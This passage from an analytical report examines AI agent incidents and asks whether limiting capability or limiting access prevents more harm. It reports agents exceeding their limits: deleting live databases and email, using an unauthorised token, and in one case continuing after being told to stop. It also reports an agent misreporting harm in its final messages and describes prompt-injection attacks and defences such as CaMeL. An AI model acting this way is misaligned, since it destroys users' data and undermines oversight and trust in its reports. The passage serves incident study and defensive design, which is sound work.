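A weaker model could have done the same damage, since wiping a database takes little skill. Better models have not reliably avoided the mistake either. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the incident in a laboratory. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their runs, and in none when the tests used a temporary database.

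### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Accounts of this incident conflict more. Both sides agree that Cost Explorer, a service that helps Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers track their bills, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete the system and build it again, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

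Amazon answered that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said somebody had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It added that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to PYMNTS, an AWS spokesperson also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless its users configure it otherwise.

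Amazon and a senior employee disagree about how many incidents there were. The employee told the Financial Times about two outages and, as quoted by The Stack, called them "small but entirely foreseeable". In its published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. According to The Decoder, Amazon said more narrowly that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service.

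The sources also disagree about whether Kiro bypassed a safeguard or had none in its way, and this conflict matters more here. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. The Decoder reports that AWS made peer review mandatory only after the incidents. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among its *additional* safeguards, which fits The Decoder's account better.

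Amazon concedes most of the argument for limiting scope, since an agent with a correctly configured role presumably could not have deleted the system. But its reply doesn't show that the AI was irrelevant. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error and points out that in this case an AI agent made it. In terms of the escape formula, Amazon has explained why the boundary yield was high, but not how likely an engineer with the same role would have been to delete a live system to repair it. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but gave no figures in its reply. It also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on permissions.

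Whether a better model would have chosen a smaller repair is impossible to judge from Amazon's reply, which never describes what Kiro did.

### The Railway token, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

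Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. Nobody had given the agent the token, so it was outside the agent's authorised scope, but it was within the agent's effective scope because it was in a file the agent could read.

Railway's account comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It differs from Crane's on two points:

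- *Whether narrower tokens existed.* Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that Crane's had the broadest access available. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.
- *Whether the backups were gone.* Crane writes that Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

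Crane wrote his post about 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old copy of the data and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records. Railway later recovered all the data, which Tom's Hardware also reports. The lasting damage was that rental offices spent a weekend without records of the people at the counter.

Crane has the stronger argument about the tokens, although he overstated it. Railway's workspace and project tokens limit where the holder can act. A token for managing a live project's domains would have needed access to that project, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that it would have been unable to delete the project's volumes. To prevent such a deletion, Crane needed a token limited to certain operations, and the only option Abdelwahab describes in those terms is a login scheme for third-party applications.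 A token restricted to the staging environment should have protected the live database, but it could not have managed live domains.

The lack of a recovery period was a separate failure. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway had reason to know that this was a problem. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee tells another customer that deletion by this route is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

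Of the five cases, this one gives the most support to concerns about capability. The agent acted much like the hypothetical one in the previous section that finds an administrator's password in a configuration file. A weaker model might have reported the mismatched credential and stopped, or failed to work out which command would delete a volume. Crane stresses that he was paying for what he calls the most capable model in the industry and had given it explicit safety rules. Still, reading a plain-text token and sending one request does not take much ability, and a model with better judgement would have checked which environment the volume belonged to. Greater ability could plausibly have made the agent both better at finding the token and less likely to misuse it.

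### OpenClaw and the inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to help with her email. She told it to look through the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent began deleting emails anyway. Yue told it from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

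Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to earn trust through this kind of trial. But the trial did not reproduce the condition that caused the failure. Yue's real inbox was much larger, and the supporting software had to condense the agent's history. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, she said the instruction disappeared in the process. The prohibitions in Ying and colleagues' experiment disappeared in much the same way.

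Reports differ on both the damage and the kind of failure. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports hundreds deleted and archived, and the AI Incident Database records only that the agent tried to delete them. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, classes the failure as an agent ignoring a safety rule, which would mean the agent had a bad disposition. Yue's explanation supports a different reading, that the agent's software had dropped the rule, which would be a memory problem. But her explanation covers only how the deletions began, and doesn't account for the agent carrying on after she told it to stop.

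Read-only access to email would certainly have prevented the deletions, and the agent could still have made suggestions. A stronger model is a less certain remedy, because no model can follow an instruction that its software has removed. A larger memory or a better summary might have preserved the instruction, and a more cautious model might have asked before deleting emails in bulk.

### What the cases have in common

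In four of the five cases, somebody had set a limit, but nothing stopped the system from exceeding it. Lemkin and Yue each typed theirs into a conversation, and Crane wrote his into the project's rules. Knight had set a numerical limit on an account, but no software enforced it. In the fifth case, Amazon says the enforced permission itself was wrong. All five systems had an effective scope far beyond their authorised scope, and the operators mostly discovered the difference from the damage.

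Limiting capability would have been a poor remedy for any of these incidents, with the partial exception of PocketOS, because the destructive steps were easy and several of the systems went wrong because they understood too little. This strongly supports limiting scope first. Capability still helps to explain why people handed over the access. Lemkin let an agent build for more than 100 hours because it was able to, and Yue connected her real inbox because the agent had done well on a test inbox.

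Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare the Replit and Kiro incidents with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 declared its love for a journalist who could close the window. They attribute the difference to how much each system was allowed to do on its own, not to capability. But the comparison doesn't hold capability fixed, since few people would have asked the 2023 chatbot to spend days building software unattended.

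The companies' responses also point towards scope. Replit separated its databases, Amazon added a reviewer and Railway made deletions reversible. Their choices partly reflect the remedies available to them, since Railway, for example, had no control over the model Crane was using. Fixes like these can also be too specific. Ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It tightened the controls on that one system but, according to the SEC, never considered whether it could stop erroneous orders from other sources.

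### The objection that these cases are famous

Famous incidents are a biased sample. Lemkin, Crane and Yue all told their own stories on X, and a deleted database makes a good story because it has an obvious victim and a simple cause. An agent may read a payroll file without anyone noticing, and a person who uses a capable model's advice to do harm elsewhere has good reason to hide it. The sample could therefore be missing the cases in which capability mattered most.

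These five incidents were chosen because they were famous and because access was already the suspected cause, so it is no surprise that they all point to access. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was at least as famous, and it supports the case for capability as a cause.

Public databases of incidents only partly solve the problem, since most of their entries start from media reports. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one database with 16 from another, and found only six in both. The databases also omit uneventful use. No public record shows how many other agents could read an equally powerful token but did not use it on the Friday that PocketOS lost its data.

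Knight's router alone shows that a system of very modest ability can cause an enormous loss if its access is broad enough. We can't tell from these five cases how often this happens, or what share of all incidents narrower access would prevent.

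## What incident counts and controlled replications show

Several groups have collected larger sets of incidents to find out which causes are common. The catalogue most relevant to this dispute comes from Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University, who also recreated the Replit deletion in a laboratory. They started with 253 reports of agent incidents since January 2025 and checked each against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 of the reports and found that the sources contradicted two more. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The final catalogue has 199 verified incidents, all involving harm that followed from an action the agent chose.

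Researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 as attacks on commercial products, and 72 caused harm in the wild. The rest come from developers' own evaluations and from threat reports. The demonstrations and the harms in the wild have surprisingly little in common. Of the 89 demonstrations, 88 involved an attacker, usually one using prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. The commonest harm was lost data (32 of the 72). The causes were as follows:

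| Cause | Meaning | Incidents in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or the like | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit a human process would require | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It left its scope to reach its goal, for instance by tampering with tests or escaping a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it) | 10 |
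| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 |
| All others | | 11 |

The labels in this table don't separate failures of capability from failures of scope, so the counts don't show that limiting scope is the better choice. For example, an agent that mistakes the live database for the test database has shown a lack of ability, but it also has a password to the live database. No label refers to a shortage or an excess of capability. When an incident had several causes, the labellers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they used "unchecked authority" only when no other label fitted. The 21 incidents with that label therefore exclude any that fitted another one, and excessive access probably contributed to many of those.

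The catalogue also leaves out incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. That makes sense for a study of agents' mistakes, but it means the catalogue can't show how common this kind of misuse is, and it is the kind that people worried about capability care about most.

Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each labelled every incident, and a third, GPT-5.6-luna, settled the 134 on which they disagreed. One of the researchers then read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with every label for attacker and cause. When GPT-5.6-luna relabelled the 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the earlier labels, it matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 incidents and on the cause in 55. This is a weaker check than it appears, because the same model had already settled many of the labels. The absence of attackers is a fairly safe finding, but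 the order of the top two causes is not, since they are only two incidents apart.

### Catalogues with other rules

Even the finding about attackers depends on which incidents a catalogue includes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Its closest equivalent to the 72 incidents is a group of 81 in which a language model or similar system acted and somebody suffered real harm. Only 34 of those 81 (42%) were failures without an adversary, compared with the Texas A&M figure of 86%.

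Both findings can be accurate because the studies counted different incidents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and threat intelligence, and counted real-world attack campaigns alongside accidents. Wang, Alam and colleagues kept threat reports separate and excluded cases with malicious owners. Ordinary accidents make up a large share of the real harm in both collections, but one collection alone is not enough to support the claim that most incidents have no attacker.

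*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the research organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception. Disposition is prominent in the list because METR's admission rules select for it.

User complaints give a better picture of everyday accidents than news stories do. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 16,586 GitHub issues about coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human readers confirmed 547 as safety failures during legitimate work. The readers, who could give a failure more than one label, labelled 134 as destructive operations and 100 as "authorisation bypass". Only one failure involved invented software packages, a common topic of earlier research.

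Al Hasan and Biswas define the bypasses as getting around explicit access controls, lists of forbidden commands or permission boundaries, so nearly a fifth of these failures involved a limit that somebody had set and that didn't hold. That supports the critics' claim that agents get past limits, though not necessarily their claim that it takes high capability. In their example, Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that left its permitted directory by typing the two dots that mean "one level up", which any properly built boundary would have blocked.

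Another case shows how hard it can be to assign a single cause. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent never checked the size of the data or the prices, and rented a business-grade database at $375 a month. Six months later the developer found a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. Either a spending cap or an agent that checked prices first would have prevented this.

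### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

A label can't prove that the cause it names produced the harm. To test that, Wang, Alam and colleagues built ROGUE-AI, a set of AI agents that turn a report into an offline experiment. They call whatever part of the environment the report blames the hazard. Each replication comes in an incident version, which contains the hazard, and a matched control, which lacks only the hazard. For a given model, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is

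τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where "do" means that the experimenters put the hazard in or took it out themselves, instead of comparing incidents that happened to have it with others that didn't.

In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search for executives in a demonstration application. As in the original incident, there is a code freeze and a shared database. A file in the project mentions that the database is shared. The project's tests rebuild the table of executives whenever they run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes the live records. In the control, the agent has the same task and the same reason to run the tests, but the database is temporary.

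When the session ends, a program inspects the database and determines whether harm occurred. The agent's own account doesn't count because it can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

The builders could accidentally bias such a test, so every build had to pass several checks. A scripted reckless agent had to cause harm in the incident version but in none of the controls, and a scripted careful agent had to cause no harm in any version. A model from a different company reviewed whether ordinary work would lead to the hazard. The builders could not add any pressure, rule or hint that was missing from the incident report.

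The team made 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, usually three times in each version. Two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna), and the other three were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The low figure for the controls mostly confirms that the builders removed what made the harm possible, because a build was supposed to pass only if even a reckless agent couldn't cause the harm in the control. The higher figure is more informative, but it applies to agents whose normal work leads them straight to a hazard, so it isn't an estimate of how often agents do damage in general use.

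Removing a hazard doesn't always narrow an agent's scope. In the Replit case it does, because the agent's tests can no longer reach the live records. In a replication of a prompt injection, the control replaces the malicious text with harmless text and leaves the agent's access unchanged. Wang, Alam and colleagues don't say how many of their hazards were matters of access.

Limited evidence suggests that the simulations are reasonably faithful to commercial software. The team ran ten of the replications, all of destructive actions, in two shipped products: Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, about as often as the same model did in the team's own software. All the harm came from one replication, in which iCloud has moved a user's files off the computer and left empty placeholders. The agent copies the placeholders,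 checks that the copies match and deletes the originals.

### Why "2% between models" is easy to misread

The result that best supports limiting scope first comes from running 108 replications on each of five models and measuring the share of runs that ended in harm. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variance in that share, while differences between models explain only 2%. Grouping the replications by root cause explains 18%, so incidents with the same root cause often turn out very differently. Wang, Alam and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task, not on the model.

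The worst model's harm rate was almost twice the best model's, so an operator who replaced the worst of the five with the best would cut the harm on these tasks by nearly half. Differences between the models still account for only about 2% of the variance in harm, because the replications differ so much. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. The 2% figure can be roughly checked from the averages. Each outcome is either harm (1) or no harm (0), and the average harm rate is about 25%, so the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The variance of the five models' averages is about 0.004, which is 2% of that.

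The percentage also depends on which models the team chose. All five are current and fairly close in ability. Adding a much weaker or much stronger model could raise the share of the variation that comes from differences between models, even with the same incidents. In the same way, a trial of five similar drugs on a hundred very different diseases would find that the disease matters most.

Some of the 75% may be due to how the replications were built. GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the existing replications. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was tested on both versions, the results matched on whether the incident repeated in only six of the 11 cases. Chance could explain part of the disagreement because there were so few runs, but two faithful versions of the same report can evidently differ enough to change the outcome.

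### Access is only part of the environment

"Environment and task" covers much more than scope. For each model, the same team took the replications in which it caused harm most often, at 85% to 98% of sessions, and changed one thing at a time. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 62% or less for the other models. An unrelated note of the same length left harm at 83% or higher. Removing the pressure from the task cut GPT-5.6-sol's harm rate to 16%.

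None of these changes removed a password or a tool. Providing a safer route wasn't enough on its own. For example, when the project contained a safe way to run the tests but the user didn't mention it, harm stayed between 67% and 100%. Harm fell to between 17% and 60% when the task named the safe way. Defences taken from the vendors' own fixes, many of which limit access, left harm in 1% to 7% of sessions, so scope is clearly an effective part of the environment to change. But the variance result doesn't show that scope accounts for most of the 75%.

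Wang, Alam and colleagues also went back to the first harmful step in each of 208 harmful sessions and had the same model choose again, with one edit at a time. In 63 sessions, the harm depended on the task requesting or pressing for that step. In 53, it depended on the agent not having seen the hazard. A session could count in both groups. In another 42, the model went ahead even with a warning directly in front of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of those 42, so this kind of failure depended a good deal on the model.

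The agents' failure to recognise hazards seems to come partly from a lack of capability. GPT-5.6-sol judged the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models. It found that in 64 of them the agent had already read output that revealed the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. It found no session in which the agent named the hazard before acting. A model that understood what an empty file meant would presumably have stopped, so making models less capable would not help prevent this kind of failure.

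### What the replications say about capability

Weaker models repeated some mistakes that current ones avoid. When none of the five models reproduced an incident, the researchers tried Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models reproduced the incident in 23 of the 51 remaining replications, with no change to the build. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model named as repeating one of these incidents, in which an agent confuses its units and sends a stranger cryptocurrency worth $441,000. This is decent evidence that improvements in models prevent some accidents by themselves.

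The evidence is also one-sided because the team tried the weaker models only where the current ones had caused no harm, so it doesn't show how they would have done on the other 57 replications. The study's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. That includes these 23 and another 16 that worked only after further rounds of diagnosis and reruns. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%.

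The five show no clear trend when compared with each other. The table lists their harm rates and, where the simulation recorded it, the share of tasks they completed in incident sessions. Completion is a crude measure of capability because finishing the task sometimes meant taking the harmful step.

| Model | Tasks completed | Harm, all replications | Harm, no attacker | Harm, untrusted instructions |
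|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40% | 18% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51% | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 19% | 26% | 0% |

GPT-5.6-sol completed more tasks than GPT-5.6-luna and did more harm. The gap was widest where the user had installed a malicious tool or package, with GPT-5.6-sol doing harm in 73% of sessions and GPT-5.6-luna in 49%. These attacks work when the agent follows the setup steps properly, so a model that gets further through its work may also trigger more of them. This is a guess, however, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks while doing relatively little harm.

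The last two columns also show a difference between kinds of incident that the average hides. For prompt injection and other untrusted instructions, the rate of harm ranged from zero to 28% depending on the model. Without an attacker, all five models fell between 20% and 31%. An operator worried about prompt injection could therefore gain much more by changing models than one worried about a badly placed production password.

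The Replit replication is an exception to that pattern. Its overall harm rate was about half, but the rate differed greatly between models. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped them in one of three, so the other two models must account for most of the damage. In the commercial products, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both stopped to ask permission because of the code freeze. All of these models can run a test suite, so the difference between them is closer to disposition than to capability.

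A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models on the same replications. The comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error removed 15. The 95% interval for the new model runs from 9% to 18%, which includes the best older model's rate of 15%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents had also built the replications, so the test was somewhat familiar to the model. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the lower rate came from better ability or more cautious training.

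No comparison in the study isolates capability. A matched control differs from the test case only in lacking the hazard, but swapping one model for another changes ability, disposition and training at once. Isolating capability would require two models that behave alike and differ only in what they can do, and it isn't obvious how to make them.

Controlled replication is also weakest for incidents where capability seems the most likely cause. The break-in at Hugging Face depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure that an offline test can't reproduce, so Wang, Alam and colleagues replicated only an early step, in which agents began using a message board that nobody had assigned to them. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of 35 agents that couldn't finish their task posted on it, compared with none of 70 when the file instead listed a read-only copy of the software repository.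 This shows that one extra service can change what agents do, but their ability to break out played no part in the result. In replications of three other escapes from evaluation environments, no tested model took the reported step.

### How autonomy changes the damage

Autonomy is the part of scope with the most incident data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository. They read 200 of them closely and grouped the problems between people and agents into 12 failure modes that covered the whole set. They classed an incident as low autonomy if the user took part in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. Human coders labeled the incidents, and two of them agreed closely on a shared sample.

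All 12 modes occur at both levels. The table shows five of them, with percentages of the 453 low-autonomy and 242 high-autonomy incidents:

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody has time to stop a visible failure | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
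| Old permissions spread into new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The user becomes unhealthily dependent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from these numbers, which reflect what people reported rather than what happened. They argue that failures take different forms at different levels of autonomy. At low autonomy, an agent that oversteps might lighten an Asian student's skin when she asks for a more professional photograph. OpenAI's Operator, working at high autonomy, bought a dozen eggs with the user's card after being asked to find cheap ones.

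The failures that nobody could repair show the same change. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and a correction held for only three days. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. High autonomy also let agents harm people who had never dealt with them. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

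This is good evidence that operators can make failures easier to catch and reverse by reducing autonomy, but poor evidence on whether doing so prevents failures. The researchers acknowledge that every mode appears at both levels partly because they derived the modes from a collection that was 65% low autonomy. A mode also counts as appearing at a level even if it occurs only five times out of 242.

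Capability also confounds the comparison. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones happened in the later years, when agents were much more capable.

The Agent Incident Registry shows why such figures are weak evidence of causation. In its records where a language model or similar system acted, the share with real harm rises from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are researchers' demonstrations or responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities, which almost never involve a victim, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous systems are attacks or accidents in the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy the same mix of sources, using all 487 records, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and nearly all of the apparent effect disappeared. The adjusted figures are also shaky, because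 some of the groups behind them contain only one or two records.

### What incident databases leave out

The most serious omission from incident databases is uneventful use. Suppose a database lists 90 accidents with broadly permitted agents and 10 with narrowly permitted ones. That list is consistent with very different accident rates, depending on how many tasks people ran with each kind. If they ran nine million with the first and one million with the second, both kinds had one accident per 100,000 tasks. If they ran five million with each, the broadly permitted agents had nine times the accident rate of the narrowly permitted ones.

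Trends in incident counts have the same problem. In the Texas A&M catalogue, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in 2026, while incidents with one rose only from 50 to 59. Agents may have become more accident-prone, but people also gave them far more work over that period, and journalists learned to look for such stories. Replications include uneventful sessions, which is their great advantage over incident databases, but they can't show how often a real agent comes across a shared database.

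A database's contents also depend on who publishes reports. One independent security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main group, and removing them raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues add that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they collect and code incidents.

Searches miss many published incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed a total of roughly 230 incidents, which makes their counts unreliable. Their categories are probably still sound, because all 23 fit the existing failure modes.

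Incident coders who rely on early news stories will also tend to record damage as more permanent than it was. The Carnegie Mellon paper, for example, describes the PocketOS agent as deleting the production database and every volume-level backup, but Railway later recovered the data.

The most useful entry in an incident record for a dispute about capability and scope would be a description of the system's access. The Agent Incident Registry lists tool access as "unknown" in all 487 of its records. In 390 of them, the sources also contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. Ezell and colleagues explain that such gaps are typical because reporting is voluntary and the logs that would establish a cause are often sensitive, so companies don't share them. They want developers and deployers to retain activity logs and details of an agent's tools and give them to investigators on request.

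Since the Hugging Face attack, METR has asked companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside experts lead or review the inquiries into the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these experts to be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then rerun an incident on the original model with narrower permissions, or on a weaker model with the original permissions, instead of guessing at the results as outside researchers have had to do so far.

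## How engineers limit scope, how well it works and what it costs

The replications show that changing an agent's surroundings can prevent most of the harm in a known incident, but engineers have to make such changes before they know what will go wrong. They usually start from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs to do its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The principle is appealing because engineers can apply it without predicting how a program will fail. If an agent has no permission to delete customer records, then a bug, an attacker or a misread request can't make it delete them.

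OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, applies the idea to language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model malfunction. OWASP traces it to one or more of three root causes:

- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools that its job doesn't require.
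- Excessive permissions: its tools have more rights than the job requires.
- Excessive autonomy: it can take high-impact actions without anyone checking them.

OWASP's page lists a poorly performing model as a trigger rather than a root cause. This classification favours limiting scope by definition, so it isn't evidence of which remedy prevents more incidents.

### Narrowing one agent's access

Suppose a company has an agent that maintains its customer database. The agent merges duplicate records, corrects addresses and deletes the accounts of customers who have left. It holds the administrator's password to the live database, and it also has a command line and a mail account. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

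The engineers first limit functionality by removing the command line and the mail account, which the job doesn't require, and leaving only a query interface. Next they separate the production credentials, so the agent works on a copy of the database and the live password stays in an account it can't use. Wang, Alam and colleagues recommend this to anyone who builds agents. But a person or a small conventional program still has to copy the corrected addresses into the live database, so the dangerous permission to change it still exists, in a place where it is easier to check.

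Some of the work requires live data. The agent only has to read records to find duplicates, so the engineers give it a read-only account that can't change or delete them. The agent could still expose data on all 100,000 customers if it had a way to send data out, so the engineers also hide the columns it doesn't use, such as payment details.

If the agent makes corrections itself, it needs some write access. Database software can grant rights by table and by operation, so the new account can update addresses and delete individual customer records but can't drop a whole table. PocketOS had no token with this kind of limit.

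A permanent password is a risk wherever somebody leaves a copy of it. Engineers replace it with a token that a login service issues for each job and that expires after 15 minutes, so a copy found in a file the next day is useless. Expiry does little to prevent damage from a mistake during the job, though, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

A cap deals with that case better. The engineers set the database to refuse any deletions beyond 20 an hour, and the rule works without distinguishing right deletions from wrong ones. The cap has to count deleted records rather than commands, because a single command can delete every record. It can't stop a slow error, since 20 wrong deletions an hour come to 960 over a weekend. A spending cap similarly limits how much the agent can spend on paid services.

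Sometimes the company wants to remove 500 closed accounts at once, so the engineers let a person approve batches above the cap. They show that person the affected customers as well as the command, because a command can look correct even when it deletes the wrong accounts.

Finally, they put the backups out of the agent's reach. Every night the company copies the database to separate storage that the agent has no credentials for. The storage keeps each copy for 30 days, even if an administrator tries to delete it. The backups limit the loss from a bad deletion to at most a day's changes and the time needed to restore the rest, but they don't make a bad deletion less likely and can't undo a leak.

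None of these limits stops the agent from writing a wrong address, because writing addresses is its job.

### Restricting an action by where its inputs came from

Permissions attach to an account, so they allow the same actions whether or not the agent has been manipulated. Suppose the agent now handles address changes that customers send by email, and the engineers give it back a mail account so that it can confirm them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the customer list. The agent's permissions don't stop this prompt injection, because the agent is allowed to read the list and send mail. Data-flow tracking software also records where each piece of data came from, and blocks an action if it uses data from a source that the rules forbid for that action.

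The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models, with ordinary software to enforce the rules. Applied to the address change, it would go like this:

1. A privileged model sees only the operator's request and writes a plan for carrying it out: read the email, extract the new address, update the sender's record, and send a confirmation. It never sees the email.
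2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, labels the address as coming from an email. Before each tool call it checks the labels against the company's policy, which might say that an email can change only its sender's record.

The attacker's text may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model can't act, and the plan has no step that forwards the customer list. If the attacker instead tries to send the confirmation to a different recipient, the policy check blocks the attempt.

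According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL achieves comparable task performance while stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in agents' tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to systems of several agents. In one example, an attacker plants instructions in a database record. The agent that queries the database and the orchestrator that directs it both receive the text through tool outputs, so they treat it as untrusted data and don't let it change the plan.

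*Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss of completed work under CaMeL as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The prediction makes sense because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. It also complicates the dispute over whether to limit capability or scope first, because a more capable model would lose less work to a limit on scope.

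The design has two weaknesses. Because the plan comes first, the design suits an address change better than an open-ended instruction such as "do whatever this customer asks". It also offers little protection when nobody is attacking. If the operator asks for closed accounts to be deleted and the privileged model writes a plan that deletes open ones, the tracking would not block the plan, because every input is trusted. Tracking alone would therefore probably have missed most of the real-world incidents in the Texas A&M catalogue.

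### How the defences did in tests

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested four kinds of defence in their ROGUE-AI replications, and also tried attacks adapted to get round some of them. The table shows harmful sessions totalled across all five models.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | With an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
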